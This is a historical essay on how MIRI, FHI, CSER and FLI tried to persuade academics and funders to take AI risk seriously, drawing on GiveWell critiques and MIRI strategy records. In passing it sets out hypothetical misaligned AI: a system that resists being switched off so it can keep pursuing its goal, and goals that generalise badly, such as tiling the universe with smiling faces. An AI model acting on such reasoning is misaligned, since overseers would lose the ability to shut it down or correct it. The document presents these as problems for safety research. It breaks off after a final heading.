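# How early advocates took AI risk to academics and technology leaders

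## Who the advocates were and how academics saw them around 2010

AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction. Between about 2009 and 2016, a few small organisations tried to persuade university researchers and the founders of technology companies that the risk was real and that research on preventing it should begin. Most of the discussion before then took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities, and few AI specialists had joined it.

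### The argument

The first of the four steps in the advocates' case is the claim that machines may come to exceed human ability. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supported it with an argument from brain emulation: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose had denied that a computer program could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that the argument requires only some artificial system that does what the brain does, whether or not it is a conventional computer. He set aside the question of consciousness because a machine that only behaved like a superior intelligence would still transform the world. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than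 not before 2100.

Such machines may then improve themselves, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers divided the process into three stages: AI at human level, AI more intelligent than any person, and AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed decades for each of the last two stages, where some advocates expected days. His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, ban or loss of interest stops the process. It also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems. Much depends on whether each gain in design ability would lead to another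 gain as large or a smaller one.

The third step is that a machine's goals need not match ours, even if it bears us no malice. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2013) passed on a common illustration of an automated furniture factory that calculates it could enormously increase its output by taking control of resources that people depend on. Price remarked that nobody expects such a factory to do philosophy, but that this does not make it less dangerous.

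The advocates concluded from this that safety work must start early. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) compared safety work on a project that might affect billions of lives to building extra safety measures into a bridge. Accepting this step does not require a confident forecast, because even a small chance of so large an event would justify some preparation. Someone could still accept the first three steps and reject this one because they think nobody can usefully make a machine safe while its design is unknown.

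### Four organisations

Only two of the four organisations that matter most here existed in 2010. The older was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was not part of any university. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the initial funding. MIRI, as the Institute has called itself since 2013, says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky recognised the safety problem between 2000 and 2003. The Institute still planned to build such an AI itself. In its tax filings up to 2006, it gave its purpose as to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote the short paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic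 Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

The Institute depended on donors. The investor Peter Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. Five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts up to $125,000. The Institute reached the public mainly through the Singularity Summit and LessWrong. The Summit was an annual conference that drew about 1,000 people by 2011. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, had over 100,000 visitors a month in 2011.

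Unlike the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that it received a small portion of the more than £70 million that the philanthropist James Martin gave the university. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. They relied partly on academic grants and felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", sometimes on subjects they thought less important. They still produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. But the ethics of human enhancement was a major focus in those years, and AI became a central research subject only from about 2010, so FHI's standing as a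 university institute did not rest on its work on AI.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge grew out of a taxi ride that Price and Tallinn shared in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer. Price was not persuaded, but he was impressed that someone with a career in software believed this. He introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had long warned about dangerous technologies, and the three founded the centre in November 2012. According to CSER's *About us*, they intended to apply some of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation to existential risk. An FHI staff member who took on the management of the new centre reported in a 2013 post, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential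 Risk*, that the founders had announced it before they had premises or long-term funding. A donation from Tallinn paid for the first activities, and an existing Cambridge humanities centre hosted it.

The youngest of the four, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was founded in 2014. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists its founders as the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark of Tufts University, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. Krakovna later worked at DeepMind, a London AI company founded in 2010. FLI's *Our history* records a launch event at MIT in May 2014. Academics ran FLI, but it was independent of any university and at first depended on volunteers. In an early description of itself, preserved in the start-up directory entry *Future of Life Institute*, FLI thanked Tallinn and Matt Wage for seed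 funding.

The four were closely connected. Tallinn gave money to three of them and helped found two, and FHI lent a member of staff to CSER. Praise from one for another was therefore weak evidence of wider acceptance. CSER and FLI are also hard to classify, because they became advocates themselves but existed partly because of earlier persuasion. Price's conversion in the taxi is the clearest example.

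### Why academics were wary

Chalmers observed that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly shown little fascination with the intelligence explosion, though one might have expected it to interest them. He knew of exceptions: Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on the subject at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. He suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had perhaps put the others off, which he thought was a shame. Chalmers himself had come to write on the subject after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Much of the testimony about academic attitudes in these years comes from people like him, who knew the universities well but sympathised with the advocates.

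The word "singularity" also caused trouble because it had at least three meanings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005, used it for ever-accelerating technological change. The novelist Vernor Vinge used it for a point beyond which nobody can predict events, and Yudkowsky preferred it to mean Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's meaning was the most widely known. In 2008 he became the driving force behind Singularity University, a separate venture that taught courses on new technology. *Singularities Surround Us*, an article published at the time by the broadcaster KQED, gave the fee as $25,000 for a nine-week summer programme and described Kurzweil's book as "something of a cult sensation".

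In *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong essay meant to help readers tell the Institute and the university apart, Joshua Fox (2013) wrote that the two had little in common beyond the name. But the Institute had contributed a good deal to the confusion. It launched the Summit with Kurzweil in 2006, and speakers there talked about whatever advanced technology interested them and only occasionally about the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil was listed on the Institute's board until 2010, although a reply to Fox's essay from someone who had read the minutes suggests that he did not know it for most of that time. As late as 2011 the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, was writing to supporters about "the growing Singularity movement". When MIRI (2013) announced its new name, it gave confusion with Singularity University as the reason.

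Academics who did get past the name found an unfamiliar kind of literature, much of it blog posts. Yudkowsky wrote his main series of essays on two blogs between 2006 and 2009. In late 2008 he and Hanson also used blog posts to debate at length how sudden an intelligence explosion would be, and the Institute later collected the exchange into an ebook. A researcher who wanted to cite or rebut the argument had few journal articles to work with. Yudkowsky, the principal author, also lacked the usual qualifications. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes him as "mostly self-educated". It is hard to establish how much this mattered to academics, but the Institute had no university post or department to make up for it.

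The advocates' writing also had its own vocabulary. The best known example is "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals are stable and good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long document that the Institute first issued in 2001, he used it for a programme of designing benevolent minds. Later terms included "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and "timeless decision theory", an account of rational choice. Newcomers had to learn these terms from the group that coined them. Friendly AI, at least, reached the centre of the field. As Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* shows, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed it in the leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, starting with the December 2009 edition. Norvig had also spoken at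 the Summit.

AI's own record was behind all this. Researchers had promised a great deal, and after the disappointments known in the field as the "AI winter", the name itself became an embarrassment. Fox recalled a software start-up, founded by a computer scientist with a doctorate, where staff did not use the phrase "artificial intelligence" even among themselves. Forecasts of the singularity invited the same suspicion. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge had given a range of 2005 to 2030, and Yudkowsky in 1996 had named 2021, a date he later disowned. Only Good's forecast had failed by 2010, but several of the forecasts relied on extending trends in computer hardware, and Chalmers, though sympathetic, thought the real obstacle was software. Yudkowsky (2006) addressed the field's reputation in the opening paragraph of a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes.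 Price listed AI's poor record among the standard objections and added that worrying about catastrophe might simply seem uncool.

### What would count as credibility

Credibility is visible only indirectly, in whether researchers engage with the arguments, peer-reviewed venues publish them, experts agree with them, and institutions commit money or positions.

Citations, published replies and conference programmes are evidence of engagement. A hostile reply counts because its author has had to deal with the argument, but laughing at the argument does not. Evidence of publication comes from journals, conference proceedings and academic presses that use peer review, in which other specialists assess a manuscript before it is accepted. Reviewers who pass a paper have judged it competent but need not believe its conclusion. Measuring agreement requires surveys, which are open to selection effects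 because the researchers who answer a questionnaire about AI risk, or travel to a meeting on it, may differ from those who don't. Grant records, job appointments and company documents show commitment. Funding is stronger evidence than praise, but one rich donor can supply it without any change of opinion among academics. Dates also need care, since CSER, for example, launched publicly in November 2012 but its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015.

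An argument can gain serious readers without bringing its advocates money. In June 2010 the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) published a post whose author held that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Support from scholars and institutions can also lead others to take an argument seriously. Pueyo (2018), an ecologist with no part in the campaign, conceded in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that superintelligence might sound fanciful, then pointed to the scholars who had endorsed the idea and to the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge.

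It is unclear whether outreach caused any such change, because AI improved quickly over the same years and would have attracted attention anyway. The advocates' planning documents cannot settle this, but they record what the advocates thought they lacked and what they planned to do about it, before anyone knew the outcome.

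## What the Singularity Institute's plans and its outside reviewers show

Between 2011 and 2014, the Singularity Institute published an unusual amount about its strategy, and GiveWell published its doubts about that strategy. These documents are poor evidence of results, partly because the Institute was writing for donors as well as critics, and partly because none compares academics' views before and after someone approached them.

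### The plan of August 2011

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. Karnofsky (2011) noted that two of its researchers, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were trying to publish the group's ideas in whatever academic venues might suit them, to improve its prestige and reach other intellectuals. Another researcher hoped to place a paper or two at a Google conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. This work was preparation for a project to build a Friendly AI, which the Institute expected to cost several million dollars. It was then spending about $500,000 a year.

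Six months later the Singularity Institute issued a strategic plan to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, gather people and money, and run itself better. Under the first aim, staff would visit universities to look for potential researchers, get to know professors who taught relevant subjects to likely recruits, and encourage professors with many suitable students to draw attention to the Institute's main ideas. They would also go to programming contests and mathematical olympiads. If its fundraising grew by $500,000, the Institute would hire two more researchers, run a two-week summer programme for olympiad-level students, and let tenured professors apply to spend their sabbaticals with it. Apart from offering those sabbaticals, the Institute planned to approach professors mainly to reach their students.

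The second aim included spreading the Institute's message through "public-facing academic deliverables", a phrase the plan does not define. According to the plan's priorities for 2011 and 2012, publishing more research would serve the mission directly and also "improve the credibility of our organization", which would help the Institute raise funds and work with the most talented researchers. The plan also commits staff to writing for KurzweilAI.net and similar websites and to seeking coverage on public radio. It does not discuss whether this might undermine the academic standing the Institute wanted.

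The Institute set itself no target for papers, citations or professors won over. MIRI (2013), as the Institute was renamed, reported that it had largely met the plan's short-term goals, but these included a redesigned website and a bigger volunteer programme as well as research. Outside records of its academic visits are rare. One is an email in which IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, invited its staff to a half-hour talk by visitors from the Institute on Friday 14 December, evidently in 2012. The email's description of the Institute comes word for word from the 2011 plan. AI specialists therefore gave the Institute a hearing, though the email doesn't record what they thought of it.

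### GiveWell's objections

Karnofsky had been following the Institute since at least 2010. He first declined to recommend it in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), and in comments under that post he agreed that a project able to cut the chance of a planet-wide catastrophe by one per cent would deserve a lot of investment. But it bothered him that the arguments he heard for giving to such projects would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the proposal and the people behind it. He compared them to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger tells an unsupported story about an enormous stake, and the victim pays because he cannot settle on a probability low enough to justify refusing. He thought most supporters gave these worries too little weight and most non-supporters were too dismissive. When he raised the point with the Institute in 2011, its staff agreed that tiny probabilities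 of success were not a good reason to donate.

In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted many of the Institute's most controversial views, including the danger from AI, but doubted that its work would help. Since he knew little about AI, he judged the Institute's arguments by how better-informed people responded to them. The famous ones mostly ignored the arguments, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed with them. Impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. Karnofsky suggested that the Institute prove itself with publications, patents or useful products such as translation software. The staff replied that their push to publish in academic journals was one such test. They were wary of products because knowledge useful for building AGI might help somebody build an unsafe one first. Someone writing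 for the Institute later objected that Murray's answers had not represented its positions well.

In May 2012 GiveWell again declined to recommend the Institute, and Karnofsky (2012) set out his own reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. His first objection was to the goal of building a Friendly AI. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the Institute designed an AI to pursue a precisely defined set of human values, proved to its own satisfaction that the design was safe, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the proof. The proof might contain a mistake, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a false picture of the world that people discovered only after it had made large changes. Cryptographers still made mistakes of the first two kinds after decades of practice. In his view, complex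 plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and this plan allowed no test before the AI began to act.

His second objection was that the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky observed that in most software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose to display the answer instead of acting on it. He saw no reason why an AGI should be different, and thought that a tool that powerful might help people solve the problem of Friendly AI. It seemed to him that the Institute's papers simply assumed an AGI would be an agent. This led to his third objection, which was that if AI tools improved gradually, they would change the world so much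 before an AGI arrived that theory written in 2012 would probably be irrelevant. He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had one, it would increase the danger.

He then turned to the Institute itself, which he thought should have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued well, given how much it said was at stake. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either agreed with the Institute's specific views, and what he had heard them say at the Summit suggested that they did not. He saw few achievements that an outsider could recognise, and few publications for the size of the staff. He was also troubled that someone had stolen $118,803 from an organisation with a budget of $541,080.

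One of these complaints directly concerns outreach. Karnofsky thought the Institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. When others rejected their arguments, they often seemed to blame those people's reasoning instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. He thought this belief also made them too selective about whose criticism they took seriously, and that they put little effort into engaging people who didn't already agree with them. If he was right, the Institute was partly responsible for its poor standing among academics, and more publicity would not have fixed it.

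Karnofsky's use of endorsements as a test is open to question. A lack of endorsements could mean that experts had examined the case and found it weak, or that they had never looked at it, and in 2011 he had acknowledged that the people best placed to answer the Institute might simply be ignoring it. It is also unclear which experts should count. After a separate exchange with Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed more about philosophy and about how people would use AI than about computer science, in remarks reproduced in the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*. An AI professor's opinion would not settle that kind of disagreement. Still, most donors, journalists and officials were in Karnofsky's position and would also rely on endorsements.

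### What the Institute conceded and what it disputed

Luke Muehlhauser joined the Institute as an intern in April 2011 and became its executive director that November. Karnofsky showed him a draft of the critique and published his response at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or mistaken in ways that the Institute had never clearly explained in writing.

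In a comment below the post he listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then the Institute had had very few peer-reviewed publications and had sometimes issued papers without the authors' names. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. Staff had drawn up lists of open research problems and of journals that might accept papers on AI risk. The Institute had no account of timeless decision theory that most researchers in the field could follow, so it had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain the theory for a leading philosophy journal. He added that all this amounted only to a "basic" level of organisational function.

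Muehlhauser was blunt about the Institute's past failings. He said that when he telephoned its advisers after his appointment, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He also said that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he was unable to run the organisation and had hoped others would do it, and that the improvements would have been impossible without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed about the money, because many of the changes had cost very little and came from a beginner's handbook for charities. His admissions deserve more trust than his predictions of improvement, since a charity's director has reason to hide such failings.

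Muehlhauser replied in full in July 2012. He granted that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to get them. This weakens the inference Karnofsky had drawn from their absence, though it also means that the Institute had done little to seek public support from eminent people in the twelve years since its founding. Muehlhauser could point to one sign of recognition that the Institute had not sought, the discussion of Friendly AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook. He also accepted that the Institute's arguments were often vague.

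He disputed most of the rest. Yudkowsky had already responded to the point about tools, arguing that a system that only recommends plans can still recommend harmful ones that its users do not understand, and that checking it would take the same expertise as designing a safe agent. Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful and therefore more tempting to build, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might not. To the charge that the Institute's scenario was too specific, he replied that there was reason for concern even without a sudden intelligence explosion, as long as machines would eventually do most tasks, they would not necessarily do what people want, and early research could help. He defended the years spent on blogs and conferences by saying that a research team needed a few million dollars a year and a pool of able people who cared about the problem, and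 that the Institute had had neither.

The reply also set out a division of labour with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). As part of Oxford, FHI could bring credibility to the subject through peer-reviewed papers, Oxford University Press books, conferences and media appearances. The Singularity Institute was free of university conservatism, so it could pursue research that the mainstream found "weird" and recruit in unusual ways, for example through Yudkowsky's essays and his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Bostrom had similarly said that an academic base made it easier to attract academics, postdoctoral researchers and policymakers, while the Institute could more easily hire people with unconventional backgrounds.

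This was a sensible account of what each organisation was good at, but it was also an admission that the Institute was poorly placed to do what it had made a top priority in its own plan a year earlier. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that the Institute had acquired something of a bad reputation, which a new organisation would not have had. He still thought it easier to reform the Institute than to start again, because it already had donors, a community of supporters and experience with a subject that reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion.

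### The turn to mathematics

Within a year the Institute had given up much of its public role. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit and that the Institute was becoming more focused on research. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called this the biggest shift in its operations since the first Summit. The Institute had worked largely on building a movement for twelve years, and it now judged that movement strong enough to supply supporters and potential researchers. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over the Institute's courses on clear thinking.

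The Institute changed its name in January 2013 as part of its agreement with Singularity University, and academic opinion influenced its choice of a new one. *Greetings From The Executive Director*, a MIRI newsletter of March 2013, reports that researchers said in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that the organisation's activities might change. "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" tells a reader very little about the mission, which MIRI regarded as an advantage.

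In April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI explained its new strategy. It would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI said it was reducing outreach because it was not clear that more would achieve much, and because FHI and the new centre at Cambridge were now addressing the public with a prestige that MIRI could not match. As an example, it cited the press coverage of the Cambridge centre's launch in November 2012.

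The timing suggests that these were not the only reasons. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the provisional decision to cut outreach was made in mid-2012, when the Institute began negotiating over Singularity University's offer to buy the Summit. The Institute would have kept running the Summit if the sale had failed. The Cambridge centre had not yet launched, so the attention it received could not have prompted the decision, though it could have confirmed it.

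MIRI argued for mathematics on the grounds that it would gain more academic "traction". It divided its past work into exposition of existing ideas, strategic research on how AI might develop and what people could do about it, and research on Friendly AI itself. MIRI judged that strategic research often failed to interest academics because it crossed several disciplines, was necessarily speculative, and rested on assumptions that other researchers might not share, such as the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A clearly stated mathematical problem avoids these obstacles, and a mathematician with the right background can understand it quickly and enjoy working on it, "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem".

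MIRI already had an example in a week-long workshop it held in November 2012. MIRI (2013) lists the participants as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem from the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot contain its own definition of truth. The group found a way around part of this limit by letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent mathematical result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented within hours, and several other professional mathematicians joined in. Further workshops would cost only about $5,000 each.

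By the measures of credibility, this counted as engagement, and it came from people more eminent than those MIRI had usually reached. But Gowers and the others were engaging with a problem in logic. MIRI explained their interest by saying that nobody had to accept its views about AI to enjoy the mathematics, which is also a reason not to count that interest as interest in AI risk.

Academic traction was only one reason for the change. MIRI also thought that good strategic research was hard to buy because very few people could do it, and that its own strength was the technical side of Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop. Its expository writing had been useful, but few people found it in journals or academic books. Thousands read it on MIRI's website, and staff sent it to dozens of interested people each month. If this account is right, the academic papers of 2011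 and 2012 served mainly as introductory material for people who had already made contact.

### Whether it was talking to the right people

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three friendly critics to discuss this strategy: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved. The wording of the 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is only approximate because MIRI edited and paraphrased it. All five belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and none held a faculty post in AI. The critics were a more receptive audience than MIRI would have found in most computer science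 departments.

Karnofsky asked at the start whether MIRI was aiming at the right group of people. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted people who would do the research themselves, not people who would influence somebody else. He had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its system safe, because he thought safety had to be part of the design from the beginning. Muehlhauser gave more weight to outsiders. He repeated that technical work got much more traction with academia, and added that it attracted more capable people, whom he then hoped to interest in AI risk. He was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and had recruited some of the workshop participants.

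Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians were the best people for the work. He also pointed out that how much outreach MIRI needed depended on whether developers could add safety measures late. If they could, researchers would have to do more work to devise those measures, but few developers would need convincing in advance. If safety had to come first, there would be less technical work, but someone would have to persuade the people building AI before they started. Yudkowsky held the second view yet put little effort into persuading them. This was consistent only because he expected a project that already shared his concern, perhaps MIRI's own, to build the first AGI.

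Karnofsky thought this hopeless because the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He thought it needed a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics, like the one that works on string theory. In his view, academics lacked only the habit of choosing problems for their importance to the world, and they would do Friendly AI well once they took it up for whatever reason. Yudkowsky believed they lacked more than that. He had watched people propose designs for a safe AI without asking how the designs might fail, a question any specialist in computer security would ask. Karnofsky replied that people say careless things about any subject they do not take seriously, and improve once it becomes a proper field. Steinhardt thought MIRI should not judge newcomers by what they proposed in at least their first hundred hours on the problem.

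None of them could settle this, as Karnofsky acknowledged, because no such field existed yet. They also disagreed about whether outsiders would listen. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to rally people behind a safety issue, and Amodei mentioned that NASA takes asteroid impacts seriously. Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easily people grasp them, starting with asteroids, then climate change, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and finally AI. He thought governments could understand the dangers up to engineered viruses, but not those after. His pessimism owed much to the example of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that he believed had tried and failed to engage academics.

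Late in the discussion Muehlhauser said the suggestion that he was neglecting universities confused him, since engaging academia was a large part of how he thought about his daily work. Yudkowsky had just given a lecture at MIT. The actual differences were narrower. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues, who built AI systems, and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. Muehlhauser was open to that, but he and Yudkowsky also worried about secrecy. Yudkowsky thought that about 90 per cent of the work on a Friendly AI would be building the AI itself to an unusually strict standard, so publishing that work might help others build an unsafe one. An organisation that withholds its best work will find it harder to win academic recognition.

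The transcript also shows how hard the ideas were to communicate, even in a friendly discussion. MIRI's best-known mathematical problem was the "Löbian obstacle". Roughly, a formal system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true, so an AI that requires proof before it acts has trouble trusting an improved version of itself that reasons in the same way. Steinhardt had thought MIRI believed it must solve this problem to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky had told him several times that the problem might not matter to a real AI, and that he valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on. He was baffled by the misunderstanding.

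Another misunderstanding arose when Yudkowsky posed a new problem on the spot, asking for an AI that can rewrite its own program but never removes its shutdown button. Steinhardt suspected that known techniques would solve it, and proposed a program that checks an input at regular intervals and halts whenever it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this described the machine the AI runs on. An AI trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't build the stack while off. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that had goals but lacked that reason. After a long exchange Steinhardt understood the problem and agreed it was real, but thought researchers should solve others first. Both sides could cite this exchange in support of their views. Steinhardt and Amodei believed a description in plain English was enough, because academics know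 how to formalize a problem they understand. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve between half and four-fifths of a problem before handing it over. Steinhardt conceded that Yudkowsky's method would attract more people, since they could get a paper out of it with little work.

Some of the disagreement was about substance, and clearer writing would not have resolved it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal was to produce smiles. In tests, it could do this only by making people happy, but given more power, it would fill the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found it implausible that anyone would build a system with such a detailed understanding of people and such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal, because they could not infer it from good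 behaviour in ten thousand tests. Steinhardt and Amodei listened carefully and shared his concern for the future, but they were not persuaded.

MIRI was also somewhat out of touch with current practice in AI. Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, were still around but had lost. Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from the older ones he had in mind. But his initial remark supports Karnofsky's advice, since an organisation that wanted to influence the builders of AI needed to know what they were building.

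Steinhardt returned to the subject with Muehlhauser in January 2014. In notes published by MIRI (2014), he suggested that MIRI's main difficulty with other researchers was perhaps cultural and communication differences more than the number of unfamiliar steps in its argument. He would have started from the harm that badly engineered systems can do, pointed out that people increasingly relied on autonomous systems, and asked how to avoid unacceptable errors. This leads to safety research without any mention of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people had not been excited by the approach.

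### MIRI's review of its outreach

By then MIRI had also reviewed its public work over the previous year. Its *2013 in Review* defines "direct" outreach as telling people about the problem of controlling a superintelligent AI, and "indirect" outreach as introducing them to other ideas, such as effective altruism or applied rationality, that might make them more receptive to that problem later. The review leaves out approaches to individual researchers, so it covers only part of MIRI's efforts to reach academics.

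Without a Summit, MIRI's direct outreach in 2013 was small. From memory, the reviewer put the audiences for its talks at 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, 55 at two smaller technology companies and 50 at a gathering of effective altruists. Only the last of these talks had led to known donations, and MIRI had no specific evidence that the others had done more than keep it in touch with existing supporters. Conversations about AI at networking events seemed to have had negligible value. MIRI invited several major journalists to its two events in the San Francisco Bay Area, but no major stories followed, and most of those who came were already close friends of the organisation. Its new website attracted about 28,600 visitors a month, nearly twice as many as the old one.

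| Kind of outreach in 2013 | What MIRI did | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Talks at two universities and three technology companies | No specific evidence of new support |
| Direct | Talks at the Effective Altruism Summit | Some donations |
| Direct | Conversations about AI at networking events | Negligible value, in MIRI's judgement |
| Indirect | New chapters and free copies of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | The most common first contact among people who later helped |
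| Indirect | Research and careers advice for the Centre for Effective Altruism | More money and attention for long-term causes, by MIRI's account |

Indirect outreach looked more effective than direct appeals. MIRI had given away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. When someone first donated or did useful research, the reviewer usually asked how they had found MIRI, and the story was now the most common answer, ahead of Yudkowsky's essays. The explanation offered was that direct appeals attracted people interested in future technology, while the story and essays attracted people who wanted to reason better, and this second group was more likely to act. MIRI therefore planned more indirect outreach for 2014.

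The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Asking only the people who went on to help creates a selection effect, because it leaves out those who read the story and did nothing or thought less of MIRI. The review also measures success by donations and research for MIRI, so an Oxford lecturer who left a talk with a better opinion of the subject would not have appeared in it. Few of the talks were more than a year old. MIRI described the review as personal and qualitative, and was still collecting data that it thought might change the findings. The review does show that, after a year of talks, MIRI could not point to a single new academic supporter gained through them.

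Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015. That June, he answered questions online under the name So8res. He agreed that the old Institute had made obvious mistakes and referred readers to Karnofsky's critique. He expected the biggest change under his leadership to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream", and said he had many opportunities that Muehlhauser had lacked a year earlier.

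By about 2016 MIRI's staff were content with their 2013 shift toward research. They had hired six researchers in two years and estimated that they spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach. Their outreach had moved from spreading ideas among intellectuals and futurists to holding discussions with AI groups and preparing joint research. MIRI found that interest in AI risk had risen sharply over those two years, and that safety researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were often better placed than its own staff to talk to sceptics. Much of the rise came after MIRI had cut back its general outreach, and its records are not enough to tell whether the earlier work contributed.

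The organisation's relations with its best-known critic also changed. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's article on MIRI. In 2024 MIRI changed course again, towards policy and public outreach. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change but wondered whether staff perhaps recruited for their technical knowledge could make the switch.

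## The argument over publishing in peer-reviewed journals

Supporters of the Singularity Institute disagreed about whether it should publish its work in academic journals. Muehlhauser, who argued the point most in public, changed his mind twice. In March 2011, the month before he joined the Institute, he wrote a LessWrong post urging it to publish in mainstream journals. In April he wrote *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation at the time). By June 2012 he no longer agreed with either post.

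### The case for journals

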